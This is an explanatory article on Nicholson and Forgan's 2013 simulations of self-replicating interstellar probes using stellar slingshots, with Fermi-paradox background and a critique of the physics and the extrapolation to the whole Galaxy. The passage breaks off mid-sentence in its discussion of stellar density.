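# Nicholson and Forgan's slingshot model of how long self-replicating probes need to explore the Galaxy

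## Why does the time needed to explore the Galaxy matter, and what was known before 2013?

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical uncrewed spacecraft that builds copies of itself as it travels from star to star. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of self-reproducing machines. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, published the first simulations of probes that both replicate and gain speed by swinging past stars. The two University of Edinburgh astronomers simulated fleets in boxes of up to 200,000 stars and extrapolated the results to the whole Galaxy. They concluded that a fleet no faster at launch than the Voyager spacecraft could explore the Galaxy in roughly 10 million years.

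### The Fermi paradox and its clock

The figure of ten million years matters because it is a short time for a galaxy. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the Galaxy's great age, which should have given other civilizations enough time to spread through it, and the lack of any sign that one has. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but he contributed little else to it. At a lunch in Los Alamos in 1950 he asked "Where is everybody?", and one of his companions later remembered him suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or not worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to achieve it. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, concludes from the surviving recollections that Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of other civilizations. Gray found no use of the phrase "Fermi paradox"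 in print before 1977.

The argument comes from Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart starts from the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he calls Fact A. He reasons that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would in time have achieved space travel and colonized it, so their absence from Earth means they do not exist. He considers and rejects four other explanations of Fact A: interstellar travel is infeasible, everyone has chosen to stay away, nobody has had time to arrive, or visitors came and did not stay. He rejects lack of time as an explanation by estimating how long a civilization would need to cross the Galaxy.

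If colonists travel at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) and each colony sends out its own expeditions, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years without pauses. Pauses about as long as the voyages roughly double that. Hart rounds up to 2 million years and uses this as his unit of time. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 units. If other civilizations exist but have not reached us yet, the first spacefaring species must have taken about 5,000 units to appear, and humans must have followed less than one unit later. Hart thinks this is too much of a coincidence to believe.

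The strength of this reply depends on the crossing time. If crossing takes 100 million years, the Galaxy is only 100 crossing times old, and the coincidence is less startling, though still uncomfortable. If crossing takes longer than the Galaxy has existed, there is no coincidence and Fact A needs no further explanation. Some estimates are that long. In 1981, William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated that the wave of colonies from a civilization with zero population growth would take 13 billion years to reach Earth.

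Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, called the crossing time the Fermi-Hart timescale and put it at 1 million to 100 million years. (Nicholson and Forgan credit the whole range to Hart, whose own figure is near the low end.) Ćirković compares this range with the age of the Earth, 4.46 billion years, and with an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. That typical head start is about 19 times the longest crossing time in his range.

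### Why machines make the argument stronger

Hart wrote about colonists and mentioned robots only in passing. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines. His probe carries a universal constructor. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes* quotes his definition of this as a machine that can make any device, given the materials and a program. It can also make a copy of itself. Tipler held that such a machine, carried by the rockets of his day, could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years.

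The change to self-replicating probes removes two objections a sceptic might raise. The first is the cost of building 100 billion probes, one for every star. Tipler argued, in a passage reproduced in the essay *Interstellar Probes* (2026) on the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, that a civilization need build only enough probes to be sure that one succeeds in copying itself in another system. After 37 doublings, a single probe becomes more than 100 billion. The second objection is that expansion requires habitable planets. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) distinguishes a species that gradually settles hospitable worlds from machines that spread indiscriminately, for which differences in habitability probably matter less.

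For self-replicating probes to explore the Galaxy, only one civilization has to launch them, once, at any point in the Galaxy's history. Hart had already objected that explanations based on choice must hold for every civilization at every period, and this objection is harder to answer if the probes carry on after their makers have lost interest or died out. Kipping uses the name Hart-Tipler conjecture for the conclusion that nobody in the Galaxy ever launched such probes, and that technologically advanced aliens have therefore never emerged here. Ćirković cautions that replicating probes make the paradox worse because they give the shortest timescales, but that it would remain without them.

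Even slow probes may have had time to explore the Galaxy. The Centauri Dreams essay reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a wavefront of probes moving from star to star at Voyager-like speeds would reach every star within 2 billion years, less than half the age of the Earth. Nicholson and Forgan's estimate is much shorter, at 10 million years, but only because their probes accelerate beyond Voyager's speed.

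### What fixed fleets could do

The early simulations left out replication. In 2007, Bjørk's *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* modelled a small number of large host probes. Each host travels to a region of 40,000 stars and releases four or eight subprobes, which repeatedly fly past the nearest star not yet visited. The subprobes then return to the host, and it moves on to another region. All the probes travel at 0.1c. Bjørk confined the search to the Galactic habitable zone, the ring where he assumed life-bearing planets were possible. It holds about a tenth of the Galaxy's stars, in some 260,000 such regions.

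Eight host probes with eight subprobes each needed 292 million years to cover 4 per cent of the zone. At that rate, the whole zone would take about 7.6 billion years. With 200 hosts, the same 4 per cent took 15.2 million years, so 25 times as many hosts cut the time by a factor of 19.

Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, tested whether better routes would speed up exploration. Finding the shortest tour of many stars is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so they took the nearest-star route and improved it piece by piece. This saved slightly more than 10 per cent. Adding probes shortened exploration far more. To explore a quarter of the habitable zone, 4 hosts needed 11.8 billion years, 8 hosts 3.1 billion, 32 hosts 221 million and 64 hosts 68 million. (Nicholson and Forgan's summary mistakenly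 gives the first two figures in millions of years.) Each host in these runs carried as many subprobes as there were hosts, so going from 4 to 8 hosts quadrupled the number of subprobes, and the time fell to about a quarter.

In both studies, exploration time fell almost in proportion to the number of craft, and very little else that the modellers tried had much effect. Replication is the obvious way to get many craft. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) had already found that replicating probes were the better choice for searches of more than a million stars. Bjørk thought they would be no harder to build than ordinary probes that must work for millions of years.

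Cotta and Morales were less sure that anyone would want self-replicating probes. They estimated that 256 hosts with 256 subprobes each could explore the Galaxy in 40 to 60 million years, which is as fast as many estimates for replicating probes and carries no risk of machines multiplying out of control. But this requires building more than 65,000 subprobes and relying on all of them to last. Nicholson and Forgan cite Cartin's *Exploration of the local solar neighborhood I* (2013) for the finding that component failures can hinder a fixed fleet even among the nearest stars, and that launching a larger fleet does not fully solve the problem. They report that nobody had simulated self-replicating probes before their own paper.

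### How a slingshot works

All these probes flew at constant speed under their own power. Real spacecraft, including the Voyagers, have often saved fuel by passing close to moving planets to pick up speed, a manoeuvre called a slingshot or gravity assist. In principle, a moving star can serve in place of a planet. Centauri Dreams' *The Interstellar Gravitational Assist* (2012) recounts that in 1963 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed using close pairs of white dwarfs, which are small, dense, burnt-out stars, to throw a spacecraft out at up to 3,000 km/s. The slingshots in the Edinburgh simulations use ordinary single stars instead.

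A probe can gain or lose speed by flying past a single star because the star is itself moving through the Galaxy. Relative to the star, the probe speeds up as it falls inwards and slows down by the same amount as it climbs away, so it leaves at the speed *u* at which it arrived. Only its direction changes, by the deflection angle, δ. The probe's velocity relative to the Galaxy is the sum of this velocity and the star's own. Since the probe now points in a different direction, the sum generally differs in length before and after the encounter, which means that the probe's speed through the Galaxy has changed. The energy comes out of the star's motion or goes into it, but the star is so massive that the effect on it is negligible.

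The size of the change follows from a little geometry. Draw the incoming and outgoing velocities in the star's frame as two arrows of length *u* from the same point, with the angle δ between them. The line that joins their tips is the change in velocity, and its length is

Δv = 2*u* sin(δ/2).

Δv is the size of the change in the velocity vector, including any change of direction, so it is generally larger than the gain in speed. If the star is at rest in the Galaxy, a right-angled turn gives a Δv of 1.4*u* and no gain in speed.

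In an idealised case, a probe moving at 9 km/s meets a star coming straight at it at 30 km/s, so it approaches at 39 km/s relative to the star. If the star's gravity turns the probe right round (δ = 180 degrees), the probe recedes from the star at 39 km/s in the direction the star is already moving, so it travels through the Galaxy at 69 km/s. Its speed has risen by 60 km/s, twice the speed of the star, but Δv is 78 km/s because its direction has also reversed. No real star can turn a probe completely round, because the path would have to run through the star's centre, and a star turns a faster probe less.

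A slingshot can also slow a probe down, depending on the geometry of the encounter. If a probe travelling at 69 km/s catches up with a star moving away from it at 30 km/s and is turned back the way it came, it leaves at 9 km/s.

### One probe and a million stars

Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, put the slingshot into a model of exploration for the first time, with a single probe that does not replicate. They filled a box with one million stars at a density of one per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) and gave the stars velocities that imitate the rotation of the Galaxy. To save computing time, they kept the stars' positions fixed, so the velocities affected only the boosts the probe received. The probe set out at 3×10⁻⁵c, about 9 km/s, which is about 3,000 times slower than Bjørk's probes. They call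 this speed comparable to Voyager's, although a reader at Centauri Dreams pointed out that the Voyagers are leaving the Solar System at 16 or 17 km/s.

They compared three flight rules. Under *powered*, the probe uses only its engines and flies to the nearest unvisited star, braking and accelerating again at each stop. Under *slingshot*, it follows the same route but never brakes, and takes whatever boost each star provides. Under *maxspeed*, it heads for the unvisited star that offers the largest boost, however far away it is. They ran the simulation 30 times for each rule, from different starting stars.

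| Flight rule | Mean time to visit all one million stars | Compared with powered |
|---|---|---|
| powered | 4.51×10¹⁰ years | – |
| slingshot | 3.99×10⁸ years | 113 times faster |
| maxspeed | 1.99×10¹⁰ years | 2.3 times faster |

The slingshot probe finished exploring much sooner because it ended up travelling nearly a hundred times faster than it started. The hundredfold gain that people often credit to slingshots in general comes from this result, which is for a single probe working alone.

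Maxspeed did poorly because the star with the best boost was often at the far end of the box, and the probe had to cross the whole box to reach it. The box is a cube 100 parsecs on a side, and one crossing at the starting speed takes about 11 million years, compared with an average of 45,000 years per star under powered flight. Individual boosts grew to 2.5 times those of the slingshot rule, but the probe had already lost billions of years by the time it was moving fast enough to make such trips quickly. Some of this delay is due to the size of the box, not just the rule.

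A single probe could not explore the Galaxy within the current age of the universe, about 1.4×10¹⁰ years, under any of the three rules. Visiting 100 billion stars instead of one million would take 100,000 times as long, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ years. Even at the speed of light, the same scaling gives between 10⁹ and 10¹¹ years, and the lower figure assumes slingshot gains that a probe moving so fast could not obtain. The times are so long because neighbouring stars are light-years apart and a lone probe has to make the 100 billion trips one after another. Forgan and colleagues saw two possible solutions, faster-than-light travel or more probes, and chose more probes.

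They did not see building enough probes as a major obstacle. They estimated that 10¹¹ Voyager-like craft could explore the Galaxy in a billion years, and that a world that makes 50 million cars a year could build that many probes within a few thousand years. Self-replication would shorten the exploration dramatically and reduce the number of probes that had to be built at home. They did not yet know how much slingshots would still help once the probes were multiplying, so they were already repeating the simulations with replicating probes.

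## How does the simulation of a replicating fleet work, and what did it find?

The main change from Nicholson and Forgan's single-probe experiment is that each probe now copies itself at every star it reaches. The launch speed, the three flight rules and the slingshot equations are the same. Nicholson and Forgan also give the times for a single probe in a box of the same size, so readers can compare the effect of replication with that of slingshots.

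### The box and the runs

As in the simulations by Forgan and colleagues, the stars are spread evenly through the box at one per cubic parsec and have velocities but fixed positions. Nicholson and Forgan used boxes of four sizes, the largest with 200,000 stars. They simulated each of the three flight rules ten times in each size of box, for 120 runs in all, and averaged each set of ten to reduce the effects of chance.

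A cube with 200,000 stars at this density is about 58 parsecs, or 190 light-years, on a side. At the launch speed of 3×10⁻⁵c, a probe would need 6.4 million years to cross it.

### From one probe to a fleet

Under the slingshot rule, a probe flying to a star collects gas and dust from the interstellar medium, the thin matter between the stars, and uses it to build a copy of itself. It releases the copy just before it swings around the star. The copy has the same velocity as its parent, so the release does not change the parent's motion. Parent and copy then each select the nearest star that no probe has visited and no other probe is heading for, so they go to different stars. Both swing around the star they have reached and leave for their new destinations, where each will release a copy of its own.

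Because the two probes leave in different directions, they get different boosts. Suppose both approach the star at 30 km/s relative to it. If the parent must turn through 10 degrees to reach its next star and the copy through 30 degrees, the formula Δv = 2*u* sin(δ/2) gives a change in velocity of about 5 km/s for the parent and 16 km/s for the copy. After many such encounters, the fleet contains both fast and slow probes, even though they are identical.

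Under the powered rule, the parent brakes as it approaches the star and releases the copy, and both then accelerate away using their own engines. Under the maxspeed rule, parent and copy choose the stars that offer the largest boosts instead of the nearest ones.

Each visit to a new star adds one probe, so the number of probes is about equal to the number of stars visited. If every probe could find a new star nearby, 18 doublings would produce more than 200,000 probes. A trip between neighbouring stars takes about 45,000 years at the launch speed, so 18 doublings would take less than a million years. But the fleet cannot keep doubling at that rate, because the unvisited stars near the starting point soon run out and later probes must travel further to find new ones.

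The model makes three large assumptions about replication. The first is that it takes no extra time. Robert Freitas, whose 1980 design for a self-replicating probe Nicholson and Forgan cite, suggested capturing comets and mining atmospheres for materials. Nicholson and Forgan's probes instead collect everything they need on the way, without stopping. This keeps the model simple, because the equations for a single probe apply to every member of the fleet, but it requires enough matter between the stars to build a spacecraft.

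The second assumption is that every copy is perfect. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that copying errors could make probes dangerous, and that civilizations would therefore refrain from building them. Frank Tipler thought designers could protect their machines against such errors, much as engineers already protect electronic systems against corrupted data. Nicholson and Forgan agree that the risk of mutation is not enough to stop every civilization from building probes. This supports the idea that somebody might launch them, but it doesn't justify assuming that 200,000 copies, let alone 100 billion, would all be free of errors.

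The third assumption is that every probe has complete and instant information about where all the others have been and where they are going. Without shared information, two probes that met at a star would choose the same next star, because they run the same program. They might then follow the same route from then on, and a whole fleet could end up travelling together. Nicholson and Forgan add that if thousands of probes arrived at an inhabited planet, it might look like an attack. To prevent this, each probe reserves its next star, and every other probe receives the reservation instantly. They admit that this is unrealistic, since no signal can travel faster than light.

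### Replication saves more time than slingshots

Under all three rules, a fleet explored the largest box far faster than a single probe. Nicholson and Forgan give only approximate times.

| Flight rule | One probe | Replicating fleet | Saving from replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| powered | about 10¹⁰ years | 5×10⁶ to 10⁷ years | about 1,000 times |
| maxspeed | about 10¹⁰ years | 5×10⁶ to 10⁷ years | about 1,000 times |
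| slingshot | about 10⁸ years | about 10⁶ years | about 100 times |
| **Saving from slingshots (powered compared with slingshot)** | about 100 times | about 5 to 10 times | |

Slingshots to the nearest star remain the fastest way to explore, but their advantage is much smaller than for a single probe. The fastest fleet would take 5 to 10 times as long without slingshots and 100 times as long without replication. Nicholson and Forgan conclude that replication matters much more than the way the probes fly.

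A slingshot fleet is only about 10,000 times faster than a single powered probe, rather than the 100,000 times given by multiplying the savings from slingshots and replication, because the two savings overlap. A lone probe visits all 200,000 stars one after another, so it has many slingshots in which to build up speed and many later trips on which to use it. In a fleet, thousands of probes travel at the same time. The box is only about 58 stars across, so a line of probes descending from the first one can reach the far side after perhaps a hundred encounters. Copies inherit the speed their parents have gained, but each line has far fewer than 200,000 chances to accelerate.

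Distance also explains the powered result. The powered fleet takes 5 to 10 million years, close to the 6.4 million years one probe would need to fly straight across the box. With enough probes, exploration time depends much less on the number of stars than on the distance to the furthest ones, and powered probes cannot cover that distance any faster.

Some news coverage nevertheless applied the hundredfold figure to the fleet. The abstract of the 2013 paper gives the figure in its second sentence, as an earlier result for one Voyager-like probe. *Self-replicating alien probes could already be here* (2013), on the news site Phys.org, repeats it in the second paragraph, as does io9's *It’s Easier for Aliens to Visit Us Than Previously Thought*, and both correctly attribute it to a single probe. Vice quotes the same sentence from the abstract but then asks readers to imagine "an entire fleet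 of probes like that", which suggests that the fleet gains just as much. An article by George Dvorsky, reproduced on the Oxford Martin School's website, wrongly credits slingshots with a "100-fold increase in efficiency" for self-replicating probes, when the correct figure for a fleet is a factor of 5 to 10.

Many reports also got the speed wrong. Phys.org, io9, The Independent's *Self-replicating alien space probes could already be in our solar system* and HuffPost's *Alien Space Probes Could Be In Our Solar System* all give the probes' speed as a tenth of the speed of light. In the simulation, the probes launch at 3×10⁻⁵c, more than 3,000 times slower, and reach only about 0.01c. The mistake may have come from the paper's summary of earlier simulations by Bjørk and by Cotta and Morales, in which the probes did fly at 0.1c. These reports leave out the most striking feature of the result,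 which is that the probes don't need to launch any faster than a spacecraft humans have already built.

The University of Edinburgh's *robotic alien space probes could already be in our solar system* (2013) lists 57 items of press coverage between July and September 2013, many with titles about alien craft that may have visited Earth or may still be nearby. The simulation provides no evidence about whether probes are hiding in the Solar System. That idea comes from the paper's introduction, which summarises an argument by Freitas that a probe might camouflage itself until a species became advanced enough to find it. The Independent reported Forgan's comment that the lack of any sighting makes it hard to believe in probe-building civilizations in the Milky Way during the last few million years.

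### The last 1 per cent of the stars

Nicholson and Forgan found that the fleets slowed down near the end. Under the powered and slingshot rules, visiting 99 per cent of the stars took no measurably longer than visiting 98 per cent. Visiting the last 1 per cent, which is 2,000 stars in the largest box, added about 40 per cent to the powered time and nearly tripled the slingshot time. Under the maxspeed rule, it took half of the total time.

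A lone probe also slows down towards the end, because the last unvisited stars are far apart. A fleet should not slow down this way, because by then there are probes all over the box and every unvisited star should have plenty of them nearby.

The delay comes from the way the probes reserve stars. A probe selects its next destination when it arrives at a star, and the first probe to reserve a star keeps it, even if another could get there sooner. Nicholson and Forgan illustrate the problem with two probes and three stars. Probes A and B are each flying to a different star, and the third star is still free. A arrives first and reserves the third star. B then arrives at its own star, which is much closer to the third, but can no longer reserve it. B must go somewhere else or stop, and the third star remains unvisited until A reaches it.

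At its launch speed, a probe takes about 33,000 years to travel one light-year. Suppose, for illustration, that the third star is 6 light-years from A when A reserves it, and 1 light-year from B's destination, which B will reach 10,000 years later. B could visit the third star 43,000 years after the reservation, but A will take about 200,000 years to get there. This delay hardly matters early in the exploration, because B and the rest of the fleet still have many other stars to visit. Near the end, a single badly assigned star can hold up the whole run.

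In electronics and computing, this kind of fault, in which two events happen in the wrong order, is called a race condition. It probably does the most damage under the slingshot rule because the probes' speeds vary so much. A slow probe can reserve a distant star and keep much faster probes away from it. Nicholson and Forgan found that completion times also varied much more from run to run under this rule than under powered flight, which they attribute to the wider range of speeds.

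Nicholson and Forgan blame the race conditions on the assumption of perfect information, but the rule for using that information is at least as much at fault. A better rule could easily use every probe's position and speed to assign B to the third star, but the simulation uses this information only to keep B away. Earlier simulations avoided the problem by giving each group of probes its own region to explore. The self-replicating fleet has no assigned regions and no chain of command.

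Nicholson and Forgan suggest several improvements for future versions of the model. The simplest is a limit on travel time. If the nearest available star would take too long to reach, the probe would stay where it is and make no copy, leaving that star for a closer probe. Too short a limit could leave isolated stars unvisited.

Another option is to assign each unvisited star to the closest probe. This would deal directly with the example of A and B, but every probe would still need to know where all the others were. Under the slingshot rule, choosing the probe that could arrive first would be better, since a fast probe far away may get there before a slow one nearby.

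The remaining suggestions would make communication more realistic. A probe could leave a beacon at each star it visits, and other probes would cross the star off their lists when the signal, travelling at the speed of light, reached them. Alternatively, a probe could leave a data box with a record of its travels and its next destination. A later visitor would compare this record with its own and update both. Data boxes need no long-distance signals, but they help only when a probe arrives at a star that another has already visited, so some trips would be wasted. Nicholson and Forgan expect these exchanges could reduce travel time. However, a fleet with delayed information would also sometimes send two probes to the same star, which never happens in their simulation.

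The slow finish makes slingshots look less useful than they are. If visiting 99 per cent of the stars is enough, the slingshot fleet needs roughly 350,000 years, little more than a third of its total time, while the powered fleet still needs between 3.5 and 7 million years. Slingshots then make exploration about 10 to 20 times faster, instead of 5 to 10, which is still far below the hundredfold gain for a single probe.

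### From 200,000 stars to the whole Galaxy

The Galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, 500,000 times as many as the largest simulated box. To estimate the time for the whole Galaxy, Nicholson and Forgan measured how exploration time grew with the number of stars across their four box sizes and assumed the trend would continue. They settled for exploring 99 per cent of the stars, which removes most of the delay from race conditions.

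They assumed that the trend follows a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in the number of stars multiplies the time by the same factor. From this they estimated that a powered fleet would explore the Galaxy in about 10⁸ years and a slingshot fleet in about 10⁷. The slingshot figure became well known. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) uses it as the example of how short the exploration time could be.

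These estimates imply that exploration time grows very slowly with the number of stars. For the powered fleet, each tenfold increase in stars would less than double it. The estimate for the powered fleet is hard to accept as it stands, because a probe that never exceeds 3×10⁻⁵c can travel only about 3,000 light-years in 10⁸ years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's width.

Nicholson and Forgan make no estimate for maxspeed, which behaved less regularly. In small boxes, a probe loses little time by flying to a distant star for a large boost. In larger boxes, the trips are longer and the probe loses more time. At about 100,000 stars, the high speeds that probes gain early on roughly make up for this loss, and the exploration time begins to level off.

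Nicholson and Forgan then ask whether it is worth programming a fleet to perform slingshots, given how much of the time saved comes from replication. They argue that exploring a few times faster matters when exploration takes millions of years, and that the advantage of slingshots should grow with the number of stars. Their rounded figures do not show this growth, since the slingshot fleet is ten times faster in the Galaxy-wide estimate, which is about the same advantage as in the largest box.

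Nicholson and Forgan also argue that slingshots save fuel, whatever their effect on exploration time. A powered probe must accelerate to 9 km/s and brake again on every trip, a total change in velocity of 18 km/s, and the fleet makes one trip for every star. A slingshot probe accelerates under its own power only once and then needs fuel only for course corrections, which the model treats as negligible. Across 100 billion stars the fuel saving would be enormous, although Nicholson and Forgan accept that it would matter less if the probes could use a renewable energy source such as starlight. They also think that higher speeds could help a probe compress the gas and dust it collects for its next copy. Higher speeds would not increase the amount collected, which depends only on how far the probe travels and how much matter lies in its path.

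## Do the physics and the extrapolation hold up?

The estimate of 10 million years depends on probes reaching about 0.01c, or 3,000 km/s, by passing ordinary stars, and still being able to turn towards the nearest unvisited star at that speed. The stars' gravity is far too weak to turn them, and a probe in the simulated box passes too few stars to gain so much speed. The extrapolation from the box to the whole Galaxy has a separate fault, which can be seen by comparing distance and speed. Little criticism has been published on these points, but anyone can check them with a few lines of arithmetic.

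### How far a star can turn a probe

The deflection angle depends on how fast a probe approaches a star and how closely it passes. The largest possible angle obeys

sin(δ/2) = 1/(1 + 2*u*²/*u*_esc²),

where *u* is the probe's speed relative to the star and *u*_esc is the escape speed at the point of closest approach. At the Sun's surface the escape speed is 618 km/s. A star can turn a much slower probe almost right round. Well above the escape speed, doubling the probe's speed cuts the turn to about a quarter. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, derives the same relation for black holes, and the formula that Nicholson and Forgan print for the largest Δv follows from it.

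A real probe could not skim a star's surface without overheating. The fixed-fleet model in Cartin's *Exploration of the local solar neighborhood I* limits the heat reaching a probe to 7 megawatts per square metre, about 5,000 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Around a Sun-like star, this keeps the probe at least about three solar radii from the star's centre.

| Speed relative to a Sun-like star | Largest turn, skimming the surface | Largest turn within Cartin's heat limit | Largest Δv, skimming the surface |
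|---|---|---|---|
| 9 km/s | 177° | 174° | 18 km/s |
| 100 km/s | 144° | 120° | 190 km/s |
| 300 km/s | 86° | 50° | 408 km/s |
| 1,500 km/s | 9° | 3° | 235 km/s |
| 3,000 km/s (0.01c) | 2.4° | 0.8° | 125 km/s |

At 0.01c, even a probe that skims a star's surface can reach only stars within 2.4 degrees of straight ahead, or about one star in 2,300. At the model's stellar density, the nearest of these would typically be 25 light-years away, compared with 1.8 light-years for the nearest star in any direction. To turn through a right angle, the probe's engines would have to change its velocity by more than 4,000 km/s, over 450 times its launch speed. Nicholson and Forgan nevertheless treat the fuel for course corrections as negligible and send slingshot probes to the nearest unvisited star, however fast the probes are moving.

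A fast probe could still reach another star, since a trip of 25 light-years at 0.01c takes only 2,500 years. But the parent probe and its copy would both have to leave within the same narrow cone of directions. The fast probes would therefore spread in a beam, leaving the stars on either side to slower probes.

Cartin's probes steer by gravity alone, so the sharpest turn on a route limits the speed of the whole journey. In simulations with 3 or 8 probes visiting the 60 nearest star systems, Cartin found almost no benefit from allowing speeds above about 0.01c, because faster probes had too few stars to aim for. Some of the best routes included extra stars only as turning points. Nicholson and Forgan cite Cartin's paper, but their flight rule doesn't include the limit on steering.

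Other kinds of star help only a little. In *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)*, Golovin, Reffert and colleagues (2022) found that about 72 per cent of nearby stars are M dwarfs, which are small, cool and red. A probe can pass close to one without overheating, but at 0.01c it would still turn by only about 2 degrees. White dwarfs are much denser, and Cartin's figures imply that a nearby one, van Maanen's Star, could turn a probe at 0.01c by about 28 degrees. But only one nearby star in 20 is a white dwarf.

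### How much speed a probe can gain

How quickly a probe can explore depends on its speed relative to the stars around it. Stars near the Sun circle the Galaxy at roughly 220 km/s, but a probe launched from one of them already shares this motion, so only the differences between the stars' velocities can help it explore faster. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) uses 30 km/s as the typical speed of stars relative to their surroundings.

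A star moving at 30 km/s can add at most twice its speed, or 60 km/s, to a probe's speed in a single pass, and can take away just as much. In 2012 a reader at Centauri Dreams objected to an older proposal for a slingshot around the Sun at 600 km/s, pointing out that a single star moves too slowly, compared with such a probe, to add much to its speed.

As a probe speeds up, each star turns it less and so adds less speed. A perfectly placed star adds about 10 km/s to a probe moving at 1,000 km/s, and little more than 1 km/s to one moving at 3,000 km/s. A probe therefore needs more than 800 passes to reach 0.01c, compared with 50 if every pass added 60 km/s, even if each pass skims the surface of a Sun-like star that happens to be moving in the best direction. A line of probes crossing the largest box makes perhaps a hundred passes, which could bring it to about 1,400 km/s at most.

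Probes that always fly to the nearest star do not pick stars whose motion would speed them up, so they lose speed on many passes. The gains slightly outweigh the losses, and a probe's speed follows a kind of random walk. It grows at first with roughly the square root of the number of passes, then more slowly because stars deflect a faster probe less. If every pass skims a star's surface, a rough calculation gives about 300 km/s after a hundred passes, 1,000 km/s after 24,000 and 2,000 km/s after a million. The single probe visited a million stars, so a hundredfold increase from 9 km/s is believable if it could go wherever gravity sent it, but a top speed of 0.01c (about 3,000 km/s) is not believable for a fleet in a box 58 parsecs across.

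It is unclear how the simulation arrived at such speeds, because neither paper shows how the code applied Δv. The program may have simply added Δv to the probe's speed. Both papers call Δv a boost, and Forgan and colleagues describe the boosts as "typically additive". But Δv includes the change in direction, so adding it to the speed would greatly exaggerate the gain. A probe would nearly triple its speed on its first close pass and reach 0.01c after about 16 such passes.

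The single-probe study also miscalculates the largest Δv for a probe travelling at 0.01c. It gives about 10⁻¹¹c (3 mm/s), but its own formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴c (125 km/s). Two of its formulas for the deflection angle have inconsistent units, though the final formula for Δv is correct. Forgan and colleagues conclude that boosts become negligible above 0.01c. This is nearly right for speed, because almost all of the 125 km/s changes the probe's direction.

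### Dyson's faster stars

A dense star can deflect a fast probe through a much larger angle than the Sun can, but a star travelling alone still cannot increase the probe's speed by more than twice its own. A large gain requires a fast-moving star, such as one in a close orbit with another dense star. Dyson's *Gravitational Machines*, first published in 1963, describes this arrangement.

Dyson's example is a pair of white dwarfs, each with the mass of the Sun and a radius of 10,000 km, with their centres 40,000 km apart. They circle each other every 100 seconds at 1,300 km/s. A probe that falls towards the pair and swings around the approaching star leaves at about twice the star's speed. Dyson writes that such a pair could give a probe a speed of 2,000 km/s, which is less than the 3,000 km/s that Centauri Dreams attributes to him. The probe would accelerate at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity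 without damage, because gravity pulls on all its parts almost equally. Even in a ship 80 metres long, the pull would vary by no more than one Earth gravity.

But such a pair loses energy as gravitational waves, and its stars would spiral together within about 40,000 years. A wider pair moving at 500 km/s would survive for many millions of years but give smaller boosts. Neutron stars are denser and could move faster still, but they lose energy so quickly that Dyson suggested a practical speed limit of about 1,000 km/s for this technology. Kipping adds in *The Halo Drive* (2019) that strong tides and radiation would make a close pass around a neutron star dangerous.

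Gould proposes a network of white-dwarf pairs as hubs for travel at about 600 km/s, or 0.002c. Surveying the whole Galaxy would take up to 50 million years, although the paper's abstract gives 10 million. The probes would need to find pairs with the right separation and reach them before the stars merged. Pairs this close merge in about 150,000 years. Nicholson and Forgan's probes instead get their boosts from whichever star is nearest.

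### From the box to the Galaxy

The powered fleet is the simplest test of the extrapolation, because none of its probes travels faster than 3×10⁻⁵c. In the largest box, 191 light-years across, the fleet took close to the 6.4 million years that one probe needs to cross in a straight line.

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. At the same speed, a probe needs 3.3 billion years to cross it, or 1.7 billion years to reach the edge from the centre. Making more copies cannot shorten these times, because they depend on the speed of the fastest probe. Nicholson and Forgan's extrapolated time of 10⁸ years is therefore 17 to 33 times too short.

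The error comes from extending the trend in the small boxes too far. Once there are plenty of probes, exploration time depends on distance, and the width of a box grows with the cube root of the number of stars. Ten times as many stars should therefore take at least 2.15 times as long to explore. Nicholson and Forgan's rounded figures, 5 to 10 million years for the largest box and 10⁸ years for the Galaxy, imply an increase of only about 1.5 to 1.7 times, and the difference compounds over a 500,000-fold increase in the number of stars. A cube with 10¹¹ stars at the model's density would be only 15,000 light-years on a side, yet a powered probe would take 500 million years to cross it. The real Galaxy is a wide, thin disc, so probes would have to travel even farther.

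The slingshot estimate of 10⁷ years requires an average speed of 0.01c for a fleet that starts at one edge of the Galaxy, or 0.005c for one that starts at the centre. The probes would have to average at least half the top speed reported in the simulation, even though they start at less than 1/300 of that speed. If slingshots brought them to between 300 and 1,000 km/s, as the random-walk calculation suggests, a straight crossing would take about 30 to 100 million years. These times are still within the usual range for the Fermi-Hart timescale, but they are 3 to 10 times the slingshot estimate.

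The slingshot result for the simulated box is easier to accept, because a probe that crosses 191 light-years in a million years needs an average speed of only 57 km/s, which slingshots around ordinary stars could provide.

### Sparse stars, moving stars and thin gas

The model packs the stars too closely together. Golovin and colleagues measured 0.08 stars per cubic parsec around the Sun, less than a twelfth of the model's density of one. The average distance between nearest neighbours is therefore about 4.2 light-years instead of 1.8, and a realistic box with 200,000 stars would be about 440 light-years across. A powered probe would need 15 million years to cross it, more than twice as long as in the model. (The single-probe study has a further discrepancy. Its powered probe averages 45,000 years per star, but 1.8 light-years at the launch speed takes 60,000 years, so something in those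 runs must differ from the description.)

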